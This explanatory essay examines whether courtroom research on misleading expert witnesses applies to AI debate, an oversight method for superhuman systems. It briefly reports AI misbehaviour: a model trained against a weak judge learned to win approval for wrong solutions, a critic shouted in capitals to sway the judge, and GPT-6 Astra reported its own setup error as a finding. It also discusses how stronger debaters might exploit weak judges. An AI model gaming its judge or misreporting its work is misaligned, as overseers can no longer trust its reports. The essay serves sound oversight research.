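# Whether courtroom evidence on misleading experts applies to superhuman AI debaters

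## The comparison between trials and AI debate

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more and reason better than they do. Their announcement post, *AI safety via debate*, compared the two systems to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". Lay people have judged expert testimony in court for centuries, and researchers have studied how well they do it, so existing evidence may help show whether AI debate would work. It is less clear whether that evidence applies, because an expert witness knows more than a juror about one subject, while the OpenAI researchers had in mind systems far more capable than their judges.

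### How an AI debate works

Debate is meant for tasks that people cannot check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper behind the post, sorts tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a machine can learn them by imitation. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when a machine performs them well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. With still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also contain mistakes, so the person has to decide whether the flaw is real. Debate extends this process by having two systems attack each other's claims until they reach one that the person can judge.

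In the basic game, both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning. After training, a user can take the first answer without holding a debate.

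Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, one debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply to that, Bali wins. The two have followed one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing every consideration for and against each place. If both are strong players and each chose the best argument available at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go cannot evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

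AI debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues state explicitly and treat as an empirical matter. They tested it with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debate. This is a toy result, but the experiment resembles a trial in one important way. Few systems in 2018 could reason better than a person, so the researchers instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, and most of an expert witness's advantage over a jury is also knowledge.

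Later experiments use large language models arguing in ordinary prose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, in front of human judges with no expertise in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, so they were still often wrong. Accuracy did not rise under consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The improvement therefore seems to have come from having an opponent.

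Debate is also used to train models. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton still draw on the courtroom, comparing the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as hard as possible whether or not the solution is sound. The actual critic fell somewhat short of this ideal. It wrote in bold and in capitals and demanded a verdict in its favour, and the team had to cap the length of its critiques to stop it from winning almost every time.

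### Who does what in a trial

Bold type and capitals are tricks of advocacy, and courts assign advocacy and expertise to different people. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, each side in a trial gathers and presents its own evidence, and a neutral fact-finder decides what happened. The fact-finder is either a jury or a court judge sitting without one. In a jury trial, the court judge rules on questions of law and on what evidence the jury may hear.

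Advocates are the lawyers who run each side's case. They choose the witnesses, question them and address the fact-finder. Their skill is in argument, so an advocate in a poisoning case need not know any chemistry, while the expert witness who does may have little idea how to win over a jury. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023), a paper written for American appellate judges, explains that an ordinary witness may normally testify only to facts that he or she observed, whereas an expert may give opinions, which are inferences from observations that the expert or somebody else made. This makes experts easy to replace. Only a few people may have seen an accident, but an advocate who dislikes one engineer's opinion of it can look for another engineer. Advocates can therefore select experts who favour their side, and being hired can also bias an expert. In an experiment that Saks cites, researchers paid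 108 experts to review the same case files and assigned them at random to one side or the other. The experts' views tilted towards the side that had hired them, without anyone prompting them.

Trials have several safeguards against misleading expert testimony, meaning evidence that rests on flawed methods or claims more than its methods support. The expert testifies under oath, and the other side's advocate cross-examines the expert to try to bring out gaps, exaggeration or bias. The other side may also call an opposing expert, and in American federal courts the judge may appoint one as well. Even sincere experts can mislead a court. Saks notes that arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of a deliberately set fire, until tests showed that the signs could not be used to distinguish arson from accidental fires. An opposing expert might have exposed this sooner,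 but only if the defence could find one. When most of the available experts are on one side, the lack of disagreement makes the question look settled.

An AI debater both supplies the knowledge, as an expert witness does, and chooses the line of argument and presents it persuasively, as an advocate does. Human experts may lack the advocate's skills, a problem Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell noticed when they considered testing debate with human experts in place of machines. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), they warn that people outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy may have no practice in constructing a coherent false story, because they have only ever tried to tell the truth. They also describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert, not knowing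 what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that an honest expert can lose because of a judge's uncorrected misunderstanding rather than a clever lie.

The rules also differ. A trial lawyer argues the client's side whatever the truth is. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, the debaters choose what to argue for and may even agree, so no debater has to lie. Many later experiments, including the one by Carro and colleagues, are closer to a courtroom because they assign a debater to the false answer. In the original game, a debater can also win by proving a single flaw in the opponent's case, whereas juries don't usually decide a case with many strands that way. Irving and colleagues still thought legal argument was a useful analogy, and expected that knowing when it succeeds or fails at reaching the truth would help in designing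 AI debates.

### Hand's problem and the rules of evidence

The most famous statement of what can go wrong came in 1901 from Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges. He asked how jurors could choose between two experts whose statements rested on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". A court calls experts because the jurors are not competent to judge the matter themselves, but when the experts disagree, it asks the jurors to judge it anyway. Hand pointed out that older courts had used other methods, such as picking jurors with experience of the subject or taking skilled people as advisers. He thought only a tribunal whose members had the specialised training themselves was competent to settle such a dispute. Saks calls it "more of an illusion than a solution" for jurors to go by which expert seems more credible.

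Court judges are in much the same position when they screen expert evidence. The essay *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes a federal judge who admitted in 1995 that he and his colleagues were "certainly no match for any of the witnesses" whose testimony they had to review. The problem is worse in one respect for AI debate. Hand's remedy was to find decision-makers who know as much as the experts, but no such people exist if the experts are machines that surpass every human specialist.

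In the forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, observes that trials are among the few debates with high stakes, strict rules and a stated aim of finding the truth. Parliamentary and election debates also have high stakes, but far fewer restraints. American evidence law admits relevant evidence by default but makes a long series of exceptions, many of which exist because fact-finders are fallible. For instance, one federal rule lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. O'Keefe reads these exceptions as a record, built up over long experience, of the kinds of argument that mislead human decision-makers. He suggests that developers could train AI debaters not to make such arguments, or that a mediator could remove them before the debate judge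 sees them.

One commenter on the post doubted that the rules had evolved towards truth as such, since a legal system also serves other purposes. O'Keefe conceded some exceptions, such as attorney-client privilege, but held that truth was the general aim. Another comment, drafted for a newsletter, approved of the project but warned that evidence law deals with guilt and innocence and may not generalise. The rules also reflect tricks that human advocates have tried on human juries, and a much more capable debater might find others. A mediator would also have to recognise a misleading argument to remove it, which is the same problem Hand raised.

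### The objection and the main reply

These worries have a common source in the capability gap, meaning how far the one who argues exceeds the one who decides in knowledge, in search (how many lines of argument it can explore) and in persuasive skill. The gap is bounded if the decider could follow the argument after ordinary explanation or study. In those terms, the objection to applying courtroom findings to superhuman debaters runs as follows:

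1. Findings about how well fact-finders detect misleading expert testimony come from trials and mock trials in which the capability gap is bounded.
2. How well a decider detects misleading argument depends on the size of the gap.
3. Superhuman AI debaters would exceed their judges by far more than any expert witness exceeds a jury.
4. So the courtroom findings do not settle how well debate judges would do against such debaters.

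The conclusion does not rule out that debate judges would do well. It also weakens the case for optimism from good court results more than the case for concern from bad ones. If jurors miss flawed testimony when the gap between them and the expert is small, and a larger gap makes flaws harder to detect, then their failure gives some reason to expect that judges of superhuman debaters would struggle too. Jurors' success at a small gap would not be similarly reassuring about a larger one.

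If the dependence in premise 2 is a slow, steady decline, court evidence would allow some extrapolation to AI debate. Irving and Askell suspected instead that debate would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it, though they offered this only as an intuition. If they are right, jurors could have performed well for as long as anyone has studied them and still fail badly against stronger debaters.

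The main reply to the objection is that the two debaters are equally strong. They can be copies of one model, so a superhuman Bob can attack any argument that a superhuman Alice devises, and the judge needs only to follow their dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and must name the first bad step. Bob defends that step, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge may not know what its terms mean, but can still see whether the conclusion follows from the statements that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy for several reasons. A debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. Some arguments may depend on concepts that the judge cannot grasp, or on a style of reasoning that the judge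 has no grounds to trust.

The reply works only if Bob can find the flaw in Alice's case and the judge can recognise it once Bob has shown it. Bob may be unable to do his part when faced with what theorists call obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the judge's part. It reports an experiment with five pairings of a stronger debating model and a weaker judging model on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear lead, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as testimony without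 testing it, much as Hand feared a jury would have to. Five pairings are few, and the two conditions held or failed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results do complicate premise 2, because a critic with no clear lead over the judge did not help, which suggests that debate may need some gap between them to help at all.

Each step of the objection needs different evidence. Premise 1 can be tested by comparing what judges and jurors know with what the experts before them know. For premise 2, mock trials and records of real cases show how well people detect misleading testimony at the gaps between expert and judge or juror found in court, and experiments that pair advisers and judges of different strengths can show what happens as the gap widens. Premise 3 can be tested by comparing AI systems with human experts in knowledge, search and persuasion. Whether the conclusion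 still holds given the reply about equal debaters depends partly on formal theory and partly on whether debaters learn to exploit their judges' predictable mistakes.

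## How far experts exceed judges in court, and AI exceeds people

The first premise of the objection is that courtroom findings come from a bounded capability gap. The gap has three parts, which are knowledge, search and persuasive skill, and an arguer can be far ahead of the decider in one and level in another. Advocates and expert witnesses also exceed fact-finders in different ways, so the premise needs checking for each of them on each part. Knowledge covers the facts, concepts and methods that the arguer has and the decider lacks. Search is looking through possible arguments before presenting one, so a team with a year to prepare has an advantage over a jury that hears the case for a week. Persuasive skill is the ability to make a claim believable, whether or not it is true.

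### Advocates and court judges

An advocate arguing before a court judge sitting without a jury addresses someone with the same legal education and often a similar working history. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *U.S. Circuit Court Judges* found that 84.7% of active judges on the US federal appeals courts had worked in private practice, about a quarter of them for 15 years or more. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, more than 70% of sitting appeals judges had spent most of their careers in private practice or as federal prosecutors, and only about 1% as public defenders or in legal aid. The Cato Institute (2019), another think tank, quotes a finding that 41% of President Obama's judicial nominees had experience as prosecutors.

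These figures show that most appeals judges once practised law, but not how many were litigators. Many lawyers in private practice draft contracts or advise companies and rarely see a courtroom. Appeals judges also review other judges' decisions and seldom hear witnesses. Brookings' *Changing backgrounds of U.S. district judges* describes a decline in appointments of trial judges from private practice, which Chief Justice John Roberts called an "important change". Trial judges may still know as much about advocacy as they used to, since appointees from lower courts have spent years watching advocates from the bench.

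The remaining gap between advocate and court judge is mostly in how thoroughly each has searched the case file. The advocate has spent months with it and chosen what to leave out, while the judge relies on both sides' written arguments and perhaps a law clerk. Persuasive skill gives the advocate less of an edge over a judge who used to argue cases for a living. That edge is larger before a jury, since few jurors have ever argued a case. The advocate's legal knowledge matters less there, because the court judge tells the jury what the law is. So it is fair to describe lawyers as only moderately more expert than the people who decide their cases.

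### Experts and fact-finders

The same description poorly fits many scientific experts. A forensic geneticist may have spent ten years learning a subject that jurors first hear about in the courtroom. Jurors may also start with mistaken ideas about it. In *Introduction*, an essay in the law journal *Judicature*, Garrett (2019) cites the legal scholar Jay Koehler's observation that many people assume forensic methods are nearly infallible.

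Court judges are supposed to do better, because American law makes them responsible for screening expert evidence before a jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess for themselves whether such evidence is scientifically sound, and many states later adopted the same approach. The Court suggested that judges consider whether a test could show the expert's theory to be wrong (falsifiability), whether the theory has been peer reviewed, the method's known or potential error rate, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Under the *Frye* test, which dates from 1923 and survives in some states, general acceptance is enough.

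The best-known evidence on whether judges can apply these ideas comes from *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), which reports telephone interviews with 400 state court judges, a stratified random sample designed to represent state judges nationwide. About 71% of the judges approached took part. A second part of the survey, which judges could complete by telephone or post, had a response rate of 81%. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But when they explained the *Daubert* considerations, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few clearly understood error rates. Most did understand peer review and general acceptance, which require less scientific knowledge.

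*Judicial Application of Daubert to Psychological Syndrome and Profile Evidence* reports how 325 judges in the same survey assessed psychological testimony, such as claims that a person's behaviour fits the profile of an abuse victim. Most of the judges neither understood nor applied falsifiability and error rate.

A telephone interview is a hard test, and a judge who cannot explain falsifiability without preparation might still follow an expert who describes how a laboratory tested its method. The survey is also 25 years old. Its results are still worrying. A judge acting as gatekeeper has to know which questions to ask, because an expert whose method has a high error rate has little reason to mention it.

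A newer survey is somewhat more encouraging. CSAFE (2025), from an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had taken part in programmes at the National Judicial College, which trains judges. Most had no background in science. CSAFE's *Insights* (2021), an earlier summary of the results, reports that they rated DNA as the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints as the least reliable, which scientific reviews broadly support. They tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, although training had no measurable association with how reliable they thought the methods were. The survey probably makes judges as a group look better than they are, since those who attend courses may be more interested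 in the subject than those who don't.

The judges' estimates of error rates were also better than those of lawyers and some forensic practitioners. A fingerprint examiner knows far more than a judge about comparing prints, but may know less about how often examiners make mistakes, which is often what a court needs to know. An expert can therefore have far more technical skill than a judge but know only slightly more, or even less, about the decisive question.

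A typical scientific expert has a large lead over a jury in knowledge but a smaller one in search, because an expert witness usually works alone or with a small staff and can try out only so many ways of presenting a result. The expert's lead in persuasion is unpredictable because persuasive skill varies a great deal. Some experts testify often and become good at it, while others are clear only with the help of the advocate's questions.

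### What keeps the gap bounded in court

Every human expert began as a lay person, which suggests that many jurors could learn the expert's subject if they had years instead of a two-week trial. Courts narrow the gap partly by teaching, but mostly by restricting what an expert may argue and giving the other side time to prepare an answer.

In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally sign a written report giving every opinion they will offer, with the reasons and data behind it. The report also lists the expert's recent testimony and pay. Unless the court sets another date, the other side must receive the report at least 90 days before trial, which leaves time to show it to an opposing expert. The other side's lawyer may then question the expert under oath in a deposition, a pre-trial interview normally limited to one seven-hour day. An expert who changes their account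 at trial has to explain the earlier one. These protections are weaker in criminal cases, where depositions are rare, although a 2022 amendment to the federal rules required fuller disclosure of expert opinions.

Courts also limit how much the fact-finder must take in. They cap the length of written arguments, and a judge may give each side a fixed number of hours to present its evidence. In patent cases, judges often hold a tutorial where both sides explain the technology before arguing about it. Federal judges can also consult a reference manual that introduces subjects such as statistics and epidemiology.

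Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the main test for admitting an expert. The expert must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the testimony must help the fact-finder. The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Some courts had left the last few requirements to the jury, admitting testimony on the view that cross-examination would expose any weakness. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made clear that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

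The committee that drafted the amendment did not want to leave it entirely to jurors to decide whether an expert's conclusion goes further than the expert's method can support, because jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to tell. That concern bears directly on AI debate. The amendment gives court judges more of this work, but their own grasp of error rates was weak in the survey by Gatowski and colleagues. Jurs, in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, cites researchers who concluded that tighter reliability standards under *Daubert* had encouraged litigants to challenge more of their opponents' experts.

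Most of these safeguards have possible counterparts in AI debate. Debates already limit the length of statements, and their designers could require debaters to disclose their evidence in advance. But a length limit restricts only what the judge reads, not how many arguments the debater considers beforehand. A legal team might try a handful of versions of an argument on a mock jury, while an AI debater might consider a million ways to fill the same ten pages and present the one most likely to win. Disclosure helps only if the opponent, which in an AI debate is another AI system, can find the flaw in what the debater discloses.

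### Where AI exceeds people

In mathematics, AI systems already search on a scale that no legal team approaches. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations for the flow of fluids such as water and air can break down and produce unlimited speeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the company first had nearly 100 AI agents work on the related Euler equations for about 50 hours, then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They found a proof after 88 hours, during which they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to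 read it all.

A month later OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Five specialists could therefore assess a proof that their whole field had failed to find, but a debate judge may not be a specialist.

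AI systems also have wide knowledge and can apply it quickly. The One Useful Thing post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, to start a business. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The post argues that such a model is nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. AI models are already more persuasive than expert humans in written exchanges.

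Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has looked for these weak spots using its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on that work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Still, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

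The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A debater that made the same mistake might defend the finding very skilfully, and a judge would need to know something about experimental design to spot the mistake.

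Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the staff standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the October and November tests are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad trait in a potential debate judge.

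The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat weaker than they are. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail. Epoch also compares the models with employees doing their own specialised jobs. A debate judge from outside the field might do worse than the models on the same tasks.

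AI models also differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, but 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's lag there is behind another AI model, not behind people. Such differences matter for debate because two models with similar overall scores may be badly matched on a particular question. Using two copies of one model avoids that problem, but the copies are likely to have the same blind spots.

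So the third premise, that superhuman debaters would exceed their judges by far more than any expert exceeds a jury, already holds for AI's capacity for search in mathematics, but not yet for every kind of work. In a debate about whether a study's design supports its conclusion, the debaters may exceed the judge by less in judgement than in search or persuasive skill, and a specialist judge may even be ahead of them. Ordinary judges may struggle to tell these cases apart, because a model's success at mathematics could lead them to trust it on matters where it is weaker.

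### What a proof checker can settle

A judge who is much worse than an AI at finding proofs may still be able to check them, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. To check a proof in Lean, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, someone first writes the theorem in a formal language with exact definitions. The proof then has to derive the theorem from accepted axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. This check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof or why its strategy works. For Navier–Stokes, another AI model spent 17 hours turning the agents' result into a form that Lean could check.

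A proof's length matters much less to a proof checker than to a person. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No mathematician could have read the original line by line in a reasonable time, but a judge who understands the statement of the theorem can use a checker to accept either version with the same confidence.

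The judge still has to understand the theorem's statement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and a reader who missed that condition would think the proof showed more than it did. Theorems about physical theories pose a similar difficulty, because the checker cannot verify that the formal definitions match what physicists mean. The judge therefore has to trust the checker and its axioms, and also know, or learn from somebody reliable, that the formal statement captures the original question. This is far easier than matching the expertise of the proof's author.

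Few disputed questions can take this form. A proof checker shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, and most disputes in court are about the premises. If the arson investigators who relied on false signs of a deliberately set fire had written their reasoning in Lean, with those signs as assumptions, the checker would have accepted a valid proof of a wrong conclusion. Other disputes involve terms such as "reasonable care", which have no exact definition, or depend on whether a witness is honest.

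Some questions fall between mathematics and these cases because a machine can check them only in part. A judge can have somebody rerun a statistical analysis or test a program on new inputs, but neither shows that the data were sound or that the tests covered the cases that matter. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions whose answers people cannot check directly, so there is little need to debate a question that a proof checker can settle. On questions that a machine cannot settle, the judge has to weigh testimony from parties who know more, as a jury does.

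## Mock-trial experiments on misleading expert testimony

A real verdict seldom shows how well a jury weighed expert evidence, because there is usually no independent record of the truth to compare it with. Psychologists therefore stage trials with mock jurors and write the expert's testimony themselves, so they know whether it is sound. Some jurors read or watch a trial in which the expert relies on a good study, while others get the same trial with a flaw added to the study. If both groups trust the expert equally, the jurors have missed the flaw.

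Students learn about most of the flaws in a first course on research methods. A study may lack a control group, so there is nothing to compare its results with. It may have a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Experimenter bias can arise when the person taking the measurements knows what the study is supposed to find. Researchers have also varied whether a psychological test is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and whether it has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure.

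### Sensitisation and general scepticism

Courts rely on cross-examination, opposing experts and judges' instructions to protect jurors from misleading testimony. Each safeguard may produce sensitisation, where jurors trust sound testimony more than flawed testimony, or general scepticism, where they trust all expert testimony less. The invented trust ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, illustrate the difference.

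| | Sound testimony | Flawed testimony |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7 | 7 |
| Safeguard that produces sensitisation | 7 | 3 |
| Safeguard that produces general scepticism | 4 | 4 |

Trust in the flawed testimony falls in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them with an experiment that includes only flawed testimony. General scepticism is somewhat useful if most experts are unsound, but it removes the advantage of the side with good evidence. A debate judge who doubted both debaters in every dispute would be no better at picking the right one.

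### Flaws that jurors notice

Jurors notice some flaws in an expert's study without help. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, wrote four versions of an expert's study for a trial involving a child victim. One was sound, one lacked a control group, one had a confound and one had experimenter bias. Jurors rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two. The experiment also varied whether the expert's study had been published. Publication raised jurors' ratings of the defendant's guilt when the study lacked a control group, even though this was the only flaw they had noticed.

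Jurors often overlook even a missing control group. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews her experiments in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In several of them, jurors missed this flaw, as well as confounds and experimenter bias. According to Kovera's summary of research on expert evidence, jurors who were more willing to think hard understood the problem of missing control groups better than other jurors.

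People also misjudge statistical evidence. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes research on DNA testimony, in which an expert may give the chance that a randomly chosen person would match the crime-scene sample. People find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000, although the two are the same. If the expert puts the chance at 1%, people also tend to conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. This is wrong because about 10,000 people in a city of a million would match the sample, and only other evidence can show which of them was at the scene.

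The courtroom setting may make jurors less critical of scientific evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, a summary of work by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera, notes that mock jurors criticised such evidence less in a trial than outside one, possibly because they assumed the judge had already checked it. Judges are responsible for checking it, but they seem to be little better at this than jurors.

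### Judges and lawyers

In an experiment that Kovera and Bradley McAuliff published in 2000, Florida judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a workplace sexual harassment case. The psychologist's study was either sound or had one of the three flaws that McAuliff and Duckworth later used. The judges admitted the testimony at the same rate in every version, and those who explained their decisions very rarely mentioned the flaw.

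Chorn and Kovera (2019) repeated the exercise using an intelligence test as the evidence instead. They asked 111 judges and 95 lawyers to assess a psychologist's proposed testimony about a child. In one version, the psychologist had used a highly reliable test without knowing what result to expect. In the others, either the test was less reliable or the psychologist expected a particular result. Neither difference affected the judges' decisions to admit the testimony or their ratings of its quality.

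The lawyers did slightly better, because they gave lower ratings to the less reliable test. But according to the dissertation behind that paper, Austin's (2013) *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, the lawyers did not write cross-examination questions designed to expose the low reliability. Some did write questions about the psychologist's expectations, even though lawyers as a group had not rated the testimony lower for that flaw.

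In an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the opposing side's expert, however good the expert's study was. They also questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed studies' designs. This may be good tactics, but objections made regardless of a study's quality don't help a judge tell a sound study from a flawed one. The same problem could arise with an AI critic that attacks every solution with equal force.

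### What cross-examination and opposing experts add

Jurors sometimes notice without help that a study has no control group. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Austin and Kovera (2015) found that well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise this flaw. An earlier experiment found no such benefit for problems with construct validity.

Chorn and Kovera also found no benefit when they showed the case of the intelligence test to 192 mock jurors. Their expert was very frank about the test. Where the testing was flawed, she said the test's reliability was only average, or admitted that her expectations might have made the results invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. Jurors who heard these answers were no better at telling good testing from bad, whether a lawyer or the judge had asked the questions.

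This result bears directly on the reply about equally strong debaters, which depends on the judge recognising a flaw once the opponent points it out. In this experiment the expert herself conceded the flaw, yet jurors did not adjust their ratings accordingly. They seem to have lacked the background to see why the flaw mattered. Kovera points out that doctoral programmes in psychology spend whole semesters teaching students to make such judgements.

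Opposing experts have a more mixed record. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave community members a written trial in which the defence called an expert whose research was either good or poor. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who criticised the methods of the defence expert's study in one version but not in another. Jurors were more likely to convict when there was an opposing expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the methods were flawed. The opposing expert therefore increased scepticism of good research as much as of poor research. Hans adds that the jurors did recognise the difference in quality. The opposing expert did not make them more sensitive to it.

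Kovera's explanation is that jurors took the disagreement itself as a sign that the research was not generally accepted, and so doubted both experts. It is easier to see that experts disagree than to understand what they disagree about. In one later experiment, by Jones and Kovera (2015), an opposing expert did produce sensitisation. That expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws one by one, and explained how each undermined the other expert's conclusion. This suggests that jurors can follow such criticism if it is explained thoroughly enough.

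Opposing experts look better in experiments on forensic science. Eastwood and Caldwell (2015), in *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, gave 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which a prosecution expert overstated what a comparison of hairs could prove. A defence expert who explained the limits of the method increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. These verdicts were better in that jurors gave less weight to invalid evidence. But the hair testimony was invalid throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the same defence expert would also have turned jurors against sound testimony.

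Hans describes two newer studies with similar results. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) found that a defence expert could cancel out fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it ruled out the defendant. An expert who discussed the method and its substantial error rate had less effect. Jurors therefore responded more to a rival conclusion than to general reasons for distrusting the method. Testimony about methods worked better in Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), where a defence witness who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner.

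Cross-examination can also lower trust in a forensic witness. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) tested people who had come to a county courthouse for jury service. They found a forensic dentist less credible after he was questioned about how subjective his judgement was and whether irrelevant information could have biased him. Subjectivity and bias are easier to grasp than test reliability, because most people have seen others' expectations affect what they see.

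Safeguards clearly can make jurors trust an expert less. There is much less evidence that they help jurors tell sound testimony from flawed testimony, mainly the results on missing control groups and the one experiment with a visual demonstration. Debate judges need to be able to make this distinction, because in a debate someone always attacks the correct answer too.

### From content to credentials

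Jurors who cannot follow an expert still have to decide whom to believe. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish systematic processing, in which people judge an argument on its merits, from heuristic processing, in which they use a shortcut such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. People tend to take shortcuts when they lack the motivation or ability to assess the argument. Jurors are usually motivated, so complex testimony should influence them mainly by making the argument harder to assess.

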